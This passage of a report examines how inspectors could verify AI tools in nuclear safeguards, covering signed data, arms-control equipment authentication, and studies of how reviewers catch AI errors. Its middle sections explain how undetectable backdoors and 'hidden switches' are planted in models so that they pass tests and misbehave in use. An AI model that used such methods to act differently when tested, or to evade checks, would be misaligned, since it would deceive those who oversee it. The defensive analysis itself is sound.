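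Developers can limit the damage even if they cannot prevent it. If the model summarizes each document separately, an instruction in one cannot change the summary of another. Developers can also deny the model permission to delete documents or change their labels, since it does not need to do either.

### Signatures, independent sensors and expert checks

Digital signatures can protect data from the moment an instrument records them. *Digital data provenance for the power grid* (2022) describes a related system that stores fingerprints of electricity-grid data so that users can check where the data came from and whether anyone has changed them. Its developers tested it in a small laboratory set-up against the sequence of attacks on Ukraine's grid in 2016. Satellite companies could likewise sign their images before sending them to the IAEA.

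A signature shows where data came from, but not whether the scene was staged. A scale at the enrichment plant would sign the weight of a cylinder even if it were filled with the wrong material. If the host holds the signing key, the signature shows only that the host sent the reading. Someone can also republish a genuine satellite image with a false date or caption. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a guide from NIST, the American standards institute, warns that technical checks can create a false sense of trust when someone takes authentic material out of context. A missing signature proves little as long as most genuine pictures online have none.

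Independent sensors can expose some of these tricks. *Pattern Of Life Analysis Of A Facility Under Nuclear Safeguards* combined several streams of data from a Los Alamos facility where IAEA inspectors train, and classified its operations more accurately than any single stream allowed. Researchers at Oak Ridge have surrounded a research reactor and a neighbouring radiochemical plant with sensors for radiation, emissions to the environment, electromagnetic signals, ground vibrations and low-frequency sound. A host would find it much harder to falsify all of these readings consistently than to edit its own log.

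The benefit of using several sensors depends on whether a single trick can deceive them all, as with repeated frames from one camera. Two cameras in the same hall are therefore weaker evidence than a camera and a radiation detector. If a satellite image looks suspicious, the IAEA could order a new one from another company. This would expose a building faked in the first image, but a decoy on the ground would appear in both, and a real lorry might have left before the second satellite passed.

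Experts already validate open-source information before the IAEA combines it with other evidence. They can contact a paper's authors, check whether a company exists and trace several reports back to one story. Visual inspection of satellite images is less reliable because fakes can now pass it, as Arndt and colleagues note. Experts also cannot validate documents that the model filters out before they see them. They could read a random sample of the rejected documents, but a small sample would probably miss the few that matter, as with the camera tool's unflagged frames.

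## Tests for tampering and hidden functions in the system itself

An independent sensor exposes false data only if the host has not altered the sensor or the software that reads it. Arms control specialists have worked on this problem for decades because nuclear weapons inspectors have to measure secret objects inside the host's buildings.

### Who holds the equipment last

The host needs to look inside the equipment to certify that it leaks no secrets, and the inspector needs to do so to authenticate that it works as intended. But anyone who can look inside can also make changes. An inspector who opened a radiation detector after the host had certified it could add a hidden recorder, and a host that opened it after the inspector had authenticated it could make it undercount. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*,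 say that each side will therefore typically want to be the last to have access. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, counts the last party with sole control of a device as its supplier, even if that party bought it off the shelf.

New START had rules for sharing access. The treaty let the host use neutron detectors to show that an object on a missile or bomber was not a warhead. Its *Annex on Inspection Activities* set out what happened when the inspecting side supplied the detectors:

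1. Before the first use, the inspecting side gave the host one item of each model to buy or examine. The host had 30 days to decide whether to permit that model. (These 30 days were not advance notice of an inspection.)
2. The inspecting side then brought up to three sets to the point of entry, where inspectors arrive in the host country. The host had eight hours to examine them and could partly take them apart while the other side watched.
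3. The sets stayed in the host country between inspections, in a secure room and in the inspecting side's own tamper-proof containers. Representatives of both sides had to be present for anyone to get at them.
4. When inspectors arrived, they examined the containers, chose a set and had up to four hours to check that it worked.

The third step was the weak point, because a set could spend months on the host's territory with only containers and seals to protect it, and Johnston's team defeated every seal it studied. In the last step, inspectors measured the background radiation and a small neutron source, twice each, and accepted the detector if the readings were consistent and its sensitivity was within about 15 per cent of the laboratory value. This would not have made up for a broken seal that nobody noticed, because a detector that undercounted only near a warhead would have passed.

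The rule for the verdict was at least simple enough to check by hand. An object was classified as non-nuclear if it gave no more than b + 4√b counts, where b was the average background count. With a background of 100 counts, the limit was 140.

These rules lapsed when the treaty expired. Russia had already announced in February 2023 that it was suspending its participation, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet*. On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that there are still no negotiations on a successor. If a future treaty requires inspectors to measure warheads directly, they will need instruments that are more complicated than neutron counters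 and harder to authenticate.

### The established measures

*Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) lists the main ways to authenticate equipment. An information barrier is the technology and procedures that keep secret measurements inside an instrument and release only an agreed result.

- In a "blind buy", the purchaser stays anonymous, so that an adversary does not know which items to alter. Tolk would include compilers, the programs that turn source code into software a machine can run.
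- Inspectors compare the hardware with a trusted "golden copy", using X-rays and microscopes, and read all the source code.
- A cryptographic hash shows whether the installed software matches a trusted copy.
- Tamper-indicating enclosures and seals protect the device while it is out of its owner's control.
- All parties carry out vulnerability assessments, much as the IAEA does for safeguards equipment.
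- In random selection, the inspector picks some devices to take apart in a trusted laboratory and never returns them to use.

Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, consider random selection perhaps the most powerful of these tools. It also eases the dispute over which side has final access to the equipment. MacArthur and colleagues propose that the two sides develop the instrument together and the host then certify several copies. The inspector chooses one copy to use and takes at least one other home to examine. The host has therefore certified whichever copy is used, but cannot know in advance which copies the inspector will open.

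An inspector might choose one of ten copies to use and two others to take apart. If the host has altered three of the ten, the chance that the inspector uses an altered copy and opens only clean ones is 3/10 × 21/36, or 17.5 per cent. Altering any other number would give the host a lower chance. With three altered, there is also a 53 per cent chance that the inspector opens an altered copy and catches the host, provided that the laboratory recognizes the alteration. The inspector has to choose the copies before the measurement, because the host will not let a device leave after it has measured a warhead.

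Tolk holds that equipment should be designed to be simple, modular, inspectable and verifiable. Kouzes and Fuller would sometimes choose an older processor over a faster one with many unnecessary features, since each extra feature needs checking. MacArthur and colleagues rule out any "black box", a part that one side does not fully understand. In *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems*, Brotz, Hymel and colleagues (2016) expect processors to be the most complex parts of such equipment and so the hardest to verify.

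This effort is necessary because ordinary performance tests do not reveal what Tolk calls a "hidden switch", a feature that lets an adversary make the equipment work correctly in tests and give altered results in use. A backdoor in a trained model works the same way.

### Replaying a secret series of settings

A hash of one program can miss changes elsewhere in the system, such as in a library the program calls or in the detector's electronics. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, tried a method that tests the whole system together. It combines fuzz testing, which gives a system random inputs to see whether it misbehaves, with differential testing, which compares the outputs of two versions.

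The inspector first records the detector's output under a long series of secret, random settings. The host then takes the detector away to certify it, and both sides make the treaty measurement. As soon as the host returns the detector, the inspector repeats the series and compares the results. If the treaty allows, the inspector can also repeat the series before the treaty measurement, in case any altered software is designed to delete itself afterwards.

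The test detector was a block of sodium iodide, which gives off light when gamma rays strike it, and measured about 10 centimetres on each side. The electronics sorted the gamma rays by energy into 1,024 channels. The team used a small caesium-137 source both for the tests and as a stand-in for a weapon. In each series the team made 100 measurements, varying the amplification and the pulse width, a timing setting.

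Two measurements of a radioactive source never match exactly, because decay is random. The team therefore compared each pair with a modified form of the reduced chi-squared statistic:

(χ²/ν)ᵢ = (1/1,024) × Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − p′ᵢⱼ)² ÷ (pᵢⱼ + p′ᵢⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the count in channel j during measurement i of the first series, and p′ᵢⱼ is the count in the repeat. The sum runs over all the channels, and a channel that is empty both times contributes zero. The modified denominator includes the expected random variation of both measurements. If the measurements differ only by chance, the result is about 1, and a much larger value suggests that something has changed. A channel that rises from 1,000 counts to 1,100 contributes 100² ÷ 2,100, or about 4.8. A rise from 100 to 110 contributes only about 0.5, so a small alteration is detectable only if the source is strong or the measurement is long.

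Vavrek and colleagues tested two kinds of tampering. Both changed a software library but not the measurement program itself, so a hash of the program would still have matched.

In the first experiment, the altered software duplicated a random 10 per cent of the gamma rays whenever the clock showed the hour of the planned inspection. A host could then present a weapon with 10 per cent of its material missing, and the detector would show 0.9 × 1.1 = 99 per cent of the proper count. The team also set the clock to random times within a three-hour period that included the inspection. With an alarm threshold of 2, the untouched system raised no alarms and the altered one raised 38 in 100 measurements. That is close to the expected rate, since about a third of the random clock times fell within the hour of the inspection.

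In the second, the altered software added or removed gamma rays to bring the total closer to an expected value. The random settings changed the true total, so the software made large corrections unrelated to a missing part of a weapon. The altered system raised an alarm in 70 of 100 measurements. The threshold here was 4, probably because the detector's response had drifted more between the two series. Even so, the first measurement on the untouched system gave a false alarm, perhaps because the detector had just started up.

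The method worked on both, but the inspector was already varying the conditions that triggered the tampering. Varying the clock makes sense because tampering is useful to the host only if it is active during the inspection. Imitating the warhead is much harder. Vavrek and colleagues point out that software that activates only when it recognizes weapons-grade uranium or plutonium would never activate in front of a caesium source. Inspectors might need uranium and plutonium test sources, which would complicate the work.

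Hidden functions that act only under narrow conditions also take a long time to find. If a function acts at 1 per cent of the possible settings, 300 random measurements have a 95 per cent chance of triggering it at least once. At 30 seconds each, they take two and a half hours. If it acts at one setting in 10,000, the same chance requires about 30,000 measurements, which take more than ten days.

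The experiment was also easier than a real inspection. The team ran both series in the same place within a few hours, whereas a treaty detector would travel, and readings from sodium iodide detectors drift with temperature. The researchers chose the thresholds partly to allow for this drift, in what they describe as a "somewhat ad-hoc fashion". Their detector used an ordinary computer, which neither side would be likely to accept near warheads, whereas purpose-built instruments have few settings to vary, and an information barrier may release as little as one to six bits of data. Vavrek and colleagues present the method as one tool among many for making cheating too difficult or expensive.

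### What carries over to a neural network

Replaying a secret series is easier with the camera tool than with a radiation detector, because the same model gives the same picture the same score, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. The IAEA could record the scores for a few thousand pictures at headquarters and compare them with the scores from the machine at the enrichment plant. This comparison could reveal changes to the model's weights (the numerical values set by training), a software library or the processor. It is more sensitive than checking which known frames the tool flags, because it can reveal a change too small to affect any flags.

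But the method needs a clean system to start from. If someone planted a backdoor during training, the first series already comes from the compromised model, so the repeat and the hash will both match.

Brotz distinguishes two kinds of comparison. In an exact comparison, inspectors check a copy bit by bit, or by its hash, against one they already trust. In a functional comparison, they establish that trust by confirming that a design has all the agreed functions and no others. With ordinary software, they can do this by comparing the source code with the requirements, then the compiled program with the source code.

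No such stages exist for the camera tool's weights. Testers can run the tool on any number of pictures to check that it flags moving cylinders, but they have no general way to confirm that it will do so in every case. A matching hash shows that the weights are unchanged but doesn't show what they do.

### Backdoors that tests cannot find

Testers also face mathematical limits on what they can find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a client who pays someone else to train a classifier. A dishonest trainer returns a model with a backdoor and keeps a secret key, which lets the trainer slightly change any input so that the model gives the wrong answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster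 than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

The first theorem concerns testers who can only submit inputs and look at the answers. It assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Nobody has proved this, but most of cryptography depends on it. If they do exist, a trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that these testers cannot detect. The altered model treats part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the trainer's chosen answer. Otherwise, it behaves like the original.

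More random testing would almost certainly not find the backdoor. If one random input in 2¹²⁸ carried a valid signature, a tester who tried a billion inputs a second for the age of the universe would have about a one in a trillion chance of finding one. Someone without the key could not make new inputs that trigger the backdoor, even after seeing examples. Someone who can read the weights might notice the signature check, but would still need the key to produce such an input.

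The second theorem covers testers who can see all the weights and the training data. It applies to a particular kind of network with a single hidden layer, which classifies an input x by the sign of a sum:

h(x) = sign of Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The gᵢ and bᵢ are random numbers, and training sets only the wᵢ. The dishonest trainer uses the client's data and follows the prescribed method, except that he or she draws the random numbers from a special distribution that depends on the key. Adding the key to the input shifts each cosine by about half a period, which changes the sign of every term in the sum and therefore of the answer.

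No efficient program can tell these numbers from random ones, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Cryptographers use the same kind of problem to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

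Goldwasser and colleagues call the second result a proof of concept. Most image models undergo long training after a random start, and the paper leaves open whether the hidden pattern would survive it. The signature backdoor can survive further training, because the paper proves that anyone can rewrite a network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves it unchanged. The IAEA therefore cannot count on retraining to remove a backdoor.

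To use either backdoor, the host must get a precise change into the model's input. This is difficult with the camera tool because lenses and lighting distort how anything in the hall appears, and digital signatures protect the footage afterwards. But an error-correcting code would let the trigger tolerate some distortion, according to Goldwasser and colleagues. Software that sorts documents is easier to attack this way because a host can publish a web page with exactly the characters it wants.

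### Programmes to detect backdoors

The largest organized attempt to find backdoors was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. It first tried to detect whether a model contained a backdoor, which it called a trojan. Later it put more emphasis on mitigation (removing a backdoor or weakening its effect). The programme produced benchmark datasets that other researchers now use. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) identifies the importance of having more than one defence as a critical insight, describes detection and mitigation as still difficult, and calls for more research.

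An inspectorate should not treat a clean scan as proof that a model has no backdoor, because benchmarks test scans against backdoors that researchers knew how to plant, and a state might use a different method. Mitigation has the advantage that the IAEA could apply it to every model, even when a scan had found nothing.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proves a more encouraging result about one class of backdoors, those an attacker plants only by giving false labels to training examples. The model has to learn the rule for the trigger from those examples, so a defender with equally many examples, correctly marked as triggers or not, can learn the rule by running the same training. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

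Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers, and the trigger depended on the number in a single secret position. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models recognized triggers with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. When the rule instead combined all 16 numbers using a secret key, accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent for both sides, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorized many of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

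The defender still needs examples of the trigger, and getting them is the main difficulty for an inspector. If nobody has noticed the backdoor at the enrichment plant, there are no examples to learn from. Software can search a model for likely triggers, and Kaneko tried this with backdoors that required different numbers of phrases to appear together. With one or two phrases, the search produced good enough examples that the defender needed no more than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender usually needed about three times as many. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

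The theorem also leaves out the poisoning that a host could most easily attempt. A host could not easily falsify labels that IAEA staff add, but it could show a certain marking only when nothing was moving. The model might then learn that the marking means nothing is happening, even though every label was correct.

Someone who runs the training or edits the weights has more powerful ways to tamper with a model. Kaneko points out that all known cryptographic backdoors enter a model through something other than the labels, such as the weights or the random numbers used in training. It therefore matters a great deal who trains the model.

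### Joint training, reproducible training and simpler models

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways for a client to verify that a trainer followed the agreed procedure. A trainer can hide a backdoor in the random numbers used in training, so the client must supply these numbers, get proof that the trainer chose them properly, or have several parties generate them together. For example, two parties can each choose a secret number and send the other a hash of it. They then reveal the numbers, add them, and keep only the last digits of the sum. The hashes prevent either party from changing its number after seeing the other's, so the result is random if at least one party chose at random.

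Two nuclear-armed states could train a model together in this way, with both approving the data and the program. But both would then have a copy of the model, and the host could use its copy to practise evasion attacks. For the enrichment plant, it would make more sense for two laboratories from different countries to train the model together, without the host.

Reproducible training needs less coordination. One laboratory trains the model and records the data, the program and the random numbers. A second laboratory repeats the training and compares the hash of its weights with the first laboratory's hash. If the hashes match, the first laboratory has not secretly edited the weights. Kouzes and Fuller require a similar step for ordinary software, in which inspectors rebuild the program from its source code with the same compiler. Repeating the training would give the IAEA an exact comparison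 in place of the functional one, which nobody knows how to make.

Small rounding differences between processors can build up during training and change the hash, so both laboratories would need the same hardware and software settings. Repeating the training is feasible for a small image classifier, but not for a model built on a large pretrained one whose developer has not disclosed the training data, because the second laboratory could repeat only the last stage. Repeating the training also does not reveal poisoned data, since both laboratories would use the same pictures.

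Another answer is to use a model simple enough for a person to check. For the camera tool, this could be a rule that flags a frame if more than a certain share of its pixels have changed since the last one. Such a rule has only a couple of adjustable numbers, so a trigger could not be hidden in it. It would probably raise more false alarms, because lamps and shadows change too. If it flagged 5 per cent of the million frames, an inspector would spend about 28 hours a year reviewing them, compared with less than six for the neural network. The extra 22 hours may be worth spending for a tool that both sides can fully understand.

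A small neural network does not offer the same assurance. The network in the second theorem has only one hidden layer, yet its backdoor is undetectable even to someone who can see every weight. For authentication, a model counts as simple only if people can work out what it will do with any input.

### One model that both sides trust

The two-sided problem would be easier if a neutral third party could look at the secrets and report only the conclusion. Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a capable AI model could play this role. Both sides would agree on one model, let it see the secret data, and receive only its verdict.

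Arms control has long had a simpler version of this idea, in which an instrument behind an information barrier measures a warhead and reports only whether it meets agreed criteria, such as containing more than a certain amount of plutonium. A capable model could answer questions that no simple threshold can settle, for example whether a set of secret production records is consistent with a declared number of warheads. But it would be the kind of black box that MacArthur and colleagues rule out.

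Certification, the host's side of the problem, looks more manageable. The equipment could allow only a fixed set of answers, so that the model cannot describe its input, and could erase all data when it loses power. Tolk warns that a short counting time could reveal a strong radiation source, and a model that took longer over some records than others could leak information similarly. The equipment should therefore always release its answer after the same delay. The treaty would also have to limit the number of questions, because although a yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, 20 well-chosen questions could determine a secret quantity to about one part in a million.

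Authentication would be much harder. Both sides would need to take part in the training or be able to repeat it, which for the most capable models would require checking an enormous amount of data. They could then use a hash to confirm that the approved weights were on the machine, and random selection to check the hardware. Because the host would choose the records, the inspector would also need assurance that they were genuine and contained no planted instructions.

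Tests would reveal less than they do with the camera tool, because the inspector would see only the verdict. Replaying a secret series would expose tampering only if the tampering changed the answer to one of the test questions. Kouzes and Fuller describe instruments with an open mode for tests, which shows the details of unclassified data, and a secure mode for real measurements, which reports only pass or fail. An inspector could compare exact scores in open mode, but a hidden switch could make the system behave differently in secure mode.

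With present methods, a shared model would be a poor choice for deciding whether an object is a warhead, and a simple threshold is often enough for that task. An enrichment plant would be a better place to try one, because the operator might not want footage of commercially secret machinery to leave the building. A jointly approved model could review the footage on site and report only whether a cylinder had moved at an undeclared time. If the inspector doubted the answer, the operator could show the relevant frames with the machinery blacked out. A host could not settle a doubt about a warhead in a similar way, because that would mean showing the inspector its design.

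## Experiments on inspectors and analysts working with AI

Human review is the usual way to catch AI errors, and the IAEA relies on it by leaving safeguards conclusions to its own staff. An inspector may notice an altered model, a forged picture or an ordinary error that every test of the tool missed. But a reviewer who approves whatever the tool produces will catch none of these, so human review needs to be tested too.

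Researchers have rarely run experiments on inspectors or analysts working with AI. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI for analysing open sources, calls human oversight "the most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible use in that field. The survey cites only one directly relevant result, from a small experiment (n = 10) in which expert reviewers accepted fabricated reports about cyber threats as often as authentic ones. For safeguards, the most relevant evidence comes from Sandia, where Zoe Gastelum, Laura Matzen and colleagues studied what people do when an image-recognition tool gives a wrong answer.

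### Searching for the letter T

Most of the experiments used a letter-search task. Each image showed ten small grey shapes on a cloudy background, and people had to decide whether one of them was a T with a centred crossbar. The other shapes had an off-centre crossbar. The task needs no special knowledge, but Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues argue in *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support* that it relies on the same mental processes as searching safeguards images.

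*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports five such experiments with people recruited online. Each person judged 120 images, 72 of which contained a T. In the first experiment they had no help. In the others, a blue box marked the shape that a machine-learning tool had supposedly identified as a T. There was no such tool; the researchers placed the boxes themselves so that they could control how often the boxes were wrong and keep the errors from falling mainly on difficult images.

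Without help, people judged 79 per cent of the images correctly, according to Gastelum and colleagues. They were right about 90 per cent of the images without a T and 72 per cent of those with one. (The 2024 paper gives 80 per cent overall, from 37 people.)

Another 208 people then used simulated tools that were right between 50 and 95 per cent of the time. A third of the errors were false alarms, a third were misses, and in the rest the tool put the box on the wrong shape when there was a T elsewhere in the image. A person who always agreed with the tool, answering "yes" whenever there was a box, would still be right when the box was misplaced. The table compares the participants with such a person.

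| Tool's accuracy, % | Score from always agreeing, % | Participants' average score, % | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67 | 87 | 20 |
| 60 | 73 | 88 | 15 |
| 70 | 80 | 91 | 11 |
| 80 | 87 | 93 | 6 |
| 90 | 93 | 96 | 3 |
| 95 | 97 | 97 | 0 |

A more accurate tool leaves fewer errors to correct, so some of this decline is unavoidable. But with the most accurate tool, the participants' judgement added almost nothing to the score.

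The researchers conclude that even a tool that is right half the time helps people, because people scored 87 per cent with it and 80 per cent without it. But some of the improvement may be due to better participants. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded 21 people who did very badly, many for clicking at random, so for the next one they recruited only online workers with a record of high-quality work. Two later experiments, with 303 and 300 people, dropped this requirement and kept the same mix of errors, but neither tested a tool that was right half the time. With a tool that was right 70 per cent of the time, people scored between 80 and 86 per cent, little better than people with no help. With one that was right 90 per cent of the time, they scored between 91 and 94 per cent, about what they would have scored by always agreeing with it.

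### Catching the tool's errors

The experienced online workers caught 94 per cent of false alarms when the tool was right 70 per cent of the time, and 89 per cent when it was right 90 per cent of the time. They caught only 66 and 52 per cent of misses at those two accuracy levels. People with no tool had found about 74 per cent of the Ts, so the tool seems to have made people worse at finding the Ts it missed. *Deep Learning Models are Only As Good as Their Users* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier experiment that did not find this effect. In that experiment, people found 75 per cent of the targets the tool had missed, compared with 74 per cent unaided, and did worse only when the box was on the wrong shape.

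False alarms are easier to catch than misses because a person only has to look inside the box the tool has drawn. To find a miss, the person has to search the whole image and may still not find it. In an experiment with 587 people, some used tools whose only errors were misses. They caught fewer than half of those misses, and the share fell from 48 per cent when the tool was 70 per cent accurate to 43 per cent when it was 80 per cent accurate and 37 per cent when it was 90 per cent accurate.

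These figures also illustrate the Sandia team's central finding, that people catch a smaller share of a tool's errors as the tool becomes more accurate. Participants answered faster with more accurate tools, which suggests that they searched less. But the evidence for the central finding is weaker than the evidence that misses are harder to catch. The decline from 48 to 37 per cent was not statistically significant, and the pattern often disappeared in the two later experiments. One group caught 28, 20 and 30 per cent of misses as the tool improved, and another caught 35, 35 and 41 per cent. Matzen and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship became less clear, and suggest that the less experienced workers caught too few errors to begin with for a further decline to show.

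The later experiments also tested different instructions. People told that images without a T mattered most caught 51 per cent of the targets that the 70 per cent tool missed, compared with 28 per cent for people told that all images mattered. The first group probably searched the unmarked images more carefully to make sure they were empty. People warned directly that the tool might miss targets caught only 30 to 32 per cent of those it missed. For an analyst, "confirm that each unmarked image is empty" may therefore be a better instruction than "remember that the tool can miss things".

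Effort also affects other kinds of checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Sandia National Laboratories' *How to multitask when nuclear nonproliferation is on the line* describes an earlier study in which people compared an inspector's list of items with the facility's list. Putting the two lists in a similar order made the work faster, but people started to overlook small discrepancies such as transposed digits, which might be all that a host changed to falsify an inventory.

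### Cooling towers and nuclear experts

To see whether the results with letters also applied to safeguards, the Sandia team showed people photographs of real structures and asked whether each contained a large curved cooling tower. Other images showed chimneys, windmills or plumes of steam. The simulated tool was right 80 per cent of the time. Most participants were again online workers, but the team also recruited a few nuclear fuel cycle experts from Sandia.

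The online workers, whom the researchers called novices, gained the most when the tool correctly marked a cooling tower, but they also lost the most when it was wrong, doing worse on those images than people who had no tool. False alarms had been easy to dismiss in the letter task, but here they misled the novices, presumably because the novices were unsure what a cooling tower looked like. The experts also benefited from correct output, but wrong output did not make them do worse than they did without the tool.

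This is encouraging for the IAEA, whose inspectors are experts, but a real effect is easy to miss in a small group. Suppose five experts judged 40 images on which the tool was wrong and 40 similar images without the tool. If the tool reduced their accuracy from 80 to 65 per cent, they would be expected to judge only six fewer images correctly with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Gastelum and colleagues also expect inspectors to behave more like novices when they encounter unfamiliar technology. This is likely at an undeclared facility, where the equipment may be of a kind they have never seen. The team's final report, *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, found that novices relied on the tool more than experts did for the most difficult cooling-tower images.

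Professional background can make people rely on AI more or less. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public on an aircraft-identification task. One group dropped their own answer for the AI's wrong one at more than twice the rate of the other. The study did not measure how often people overlooked something because the AI had failed to point it out, which is the more important error for inspectors. Results from online workers, cadets or even nuclear engineers are a poor substitute for testing the tool's intended users on the pictures they will see.

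### Accepting more false alarms

People are bad at noticing what a tool misses, so Gastelum and colleagues advise developers to lower its threshold for flagging something. This causes more false alarms, but an inspector or a colleague can dismiss them.

One result from the letter task supports this advice. Among people whose tool was right 90 per cent of the time, those who saw mostly false alarms caught 44 per cent of the tool's misses, compared with 26 per cent for those who saw mostly misses. The difference was not statistically significant, but it may mean that frequent visible errors keep people alert. But Matzen and colleagues cite experiments in which people did a second task at the same time, and frequent false alarms did more harm than misses because people had to stop and check every alert.

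In the letter task, people saw every image, so they had at least a chance of finding an unmarked T. An inspector at the enrichment plant who looks only at the frames the camera tool flags has no chance of finding a relevant frame it missed. This strengthens the case for a lower threshold, but because relevant frames are rare, inspectors would have to review many irrelevant frames for each extra relevant one they found.

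Suppose a lower threshold cuts the tool's misses from 1 to 0.1 per cent and raises false alarms from 1 to 10 per cent. This would add about seven false alarms for each extra target found in the letter task, where most images contain a target. It would add about a million for each extra relevant frame found at the plant, where ten frames in a million are relevant. The inspector's yearly review would grow from less than 6 hours to about 56, and the tool would flag one more relevant frame every 11 years. The gain would disappear if the longer review made the inspector even 1 per cent less likely to recognize a relevant frame.

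The calculation changes if the host is hiding cylinders. Suppose partial covers make the tool miss half of the relevant frames, and the lower threshold cuts the miss rate to 10 per cent. The inspector would then find four more relevant frames a year for the same 50 extra hours, which is easily worth the time. The IAEA should therefore choose the threshold using the miss rate from deception experiments, because the rate from an ordinary reliability test would make checking the extra false alarms look like a waste of time.

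Medical screening faces a similar trade-off. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* tested three AI tools on chest X-rays from health screening. All three detected more suspected cancers than the doctors who normally read the images first, but they raised between 65 and 147 false alarms per 1,000 examinations, compared with 2 for the doctors.

### Harder conditions in real inspections

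In the letter task, 60 per cent of the images contained a target, but only about 0.1 per cent of the frames flagged by the camera tool are relevant. People are worse at finding things they rarely see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. If an inspector missed 30 per cent of the relevant frames that the tool flagged, the tool and the inspector together would catch 0.99 × 0.7, or about 69 per cent, of the relevant frames.

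The real figure could be better, because a cylinder in the middle of an empty hall is easier to see than a target in a cluttered picture. The effect of rarity also varies between tasks. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reviews experiments in which people compared faces with identity photographs, as border guards do. Two found no significant effect when mismatches were rare, while a third found that people were significantly worse at detecting rare mismatches.

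Another limitation of the Sandia team's experiments is that the simulated errors fell on easy and hard images alike. A real tool tends to fail on hard images, such as those of a cylinder half hidden behind others, which people also find hard. Suppose a tool misses 20 per cent of targets and a person working alone misses 26 per cent. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same target about 5 per cent of the time. If they have trouble with the same images, that figure could be as high as 20 per cent. A host seeking to deceive inspectors would look for images that are hard for both, but nobody in these experiments chose the errors to deceive the participants.

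The participants also had little reason to try hard. They earned two dollars for a task that took around ten minutes, and Matzen and colleagues call the lack of motivation a major limitation. Inspectors know that their work matters, so they may be more careful. But they may also use the same tool for years, and a ten-minute task is too short to show whether they would stop checking it after months without an important error. There were also few errors to measure, because the tool was right 90 per cent of the time and most participants who used it saw only four misses each.

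### Trust after an error

An inspector can also trust a tool too little. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators or social-media moderators, and showed them 14 images with an AI's answers. Most saw one false alarm, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point, and the rest saw none. All participants then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

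Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last. In the military setting, people who saw a severe error at the end rated the AI about 0.85 points lower than people who saw no error. An error at the beginning lowered trust less, and some participants wrote that the later correct answers had persuaded them to trust the AI. The order of examples in a demonstration could therefore affect how much an inspectorate trusts a tool, even if its accuracy stays the same.

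Freel and colleagues measured trust after false alarms, not whether people made better decisions. Inspectors seldom learn of a miss, so they might come to distrust a camera tool that raises 10,000 harmless false alarms a year and trust one that stays quiet because someone has altered it.

### Test cases in live work

Airports use threat image projection to keep screeners alert. The software inserts stored pictures of guns, knives or explosives into the X-ray images of real luggage. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this makes threats less rare, gives screeners frequent feedback and measures their performance. A screener who spots the inserted threat learns at once that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains.

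The same method could be applied to the camera tool by adding about 91 test frames showing undeclared movements. These would raise the share of relevant frames among the flagged ones from 0.1 to 1 per cent and take an inspector only about three minutes to review. They would also make it possible to measure the inspector's performance, for which ten real frames a year are too few. If the inspector caught 82 of the 91, the true detection rate would probably be between 82 and 95 per cent.

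If the IAEA added the test frames to the footage before the tool processed it, the test would cover the tool and the inspector together. If the tool flagged 99 per cent of the test frames and the inspector recognized 90 per cent of those, together they would catch about 89 per cent. This combined rate is more useful to the Board of Governors than either rate alone, because a safeguards finding depends on both the tool and the inspector. The IAEA would have to keep the original footage separate and remove every test frame before anyone wrote a finding, since a forgotten one could lead to a false accusation.

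If test frames all show cylinders in plain view, inspectors may get better at spotting those and still overlook one under a tarpaulin. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes an experiment on whether practice cases also help people find targets that look different from them. Frames from deception experiments would make good test frames, especially those in which a cover or a printed pattern nearly hid the cylinder.

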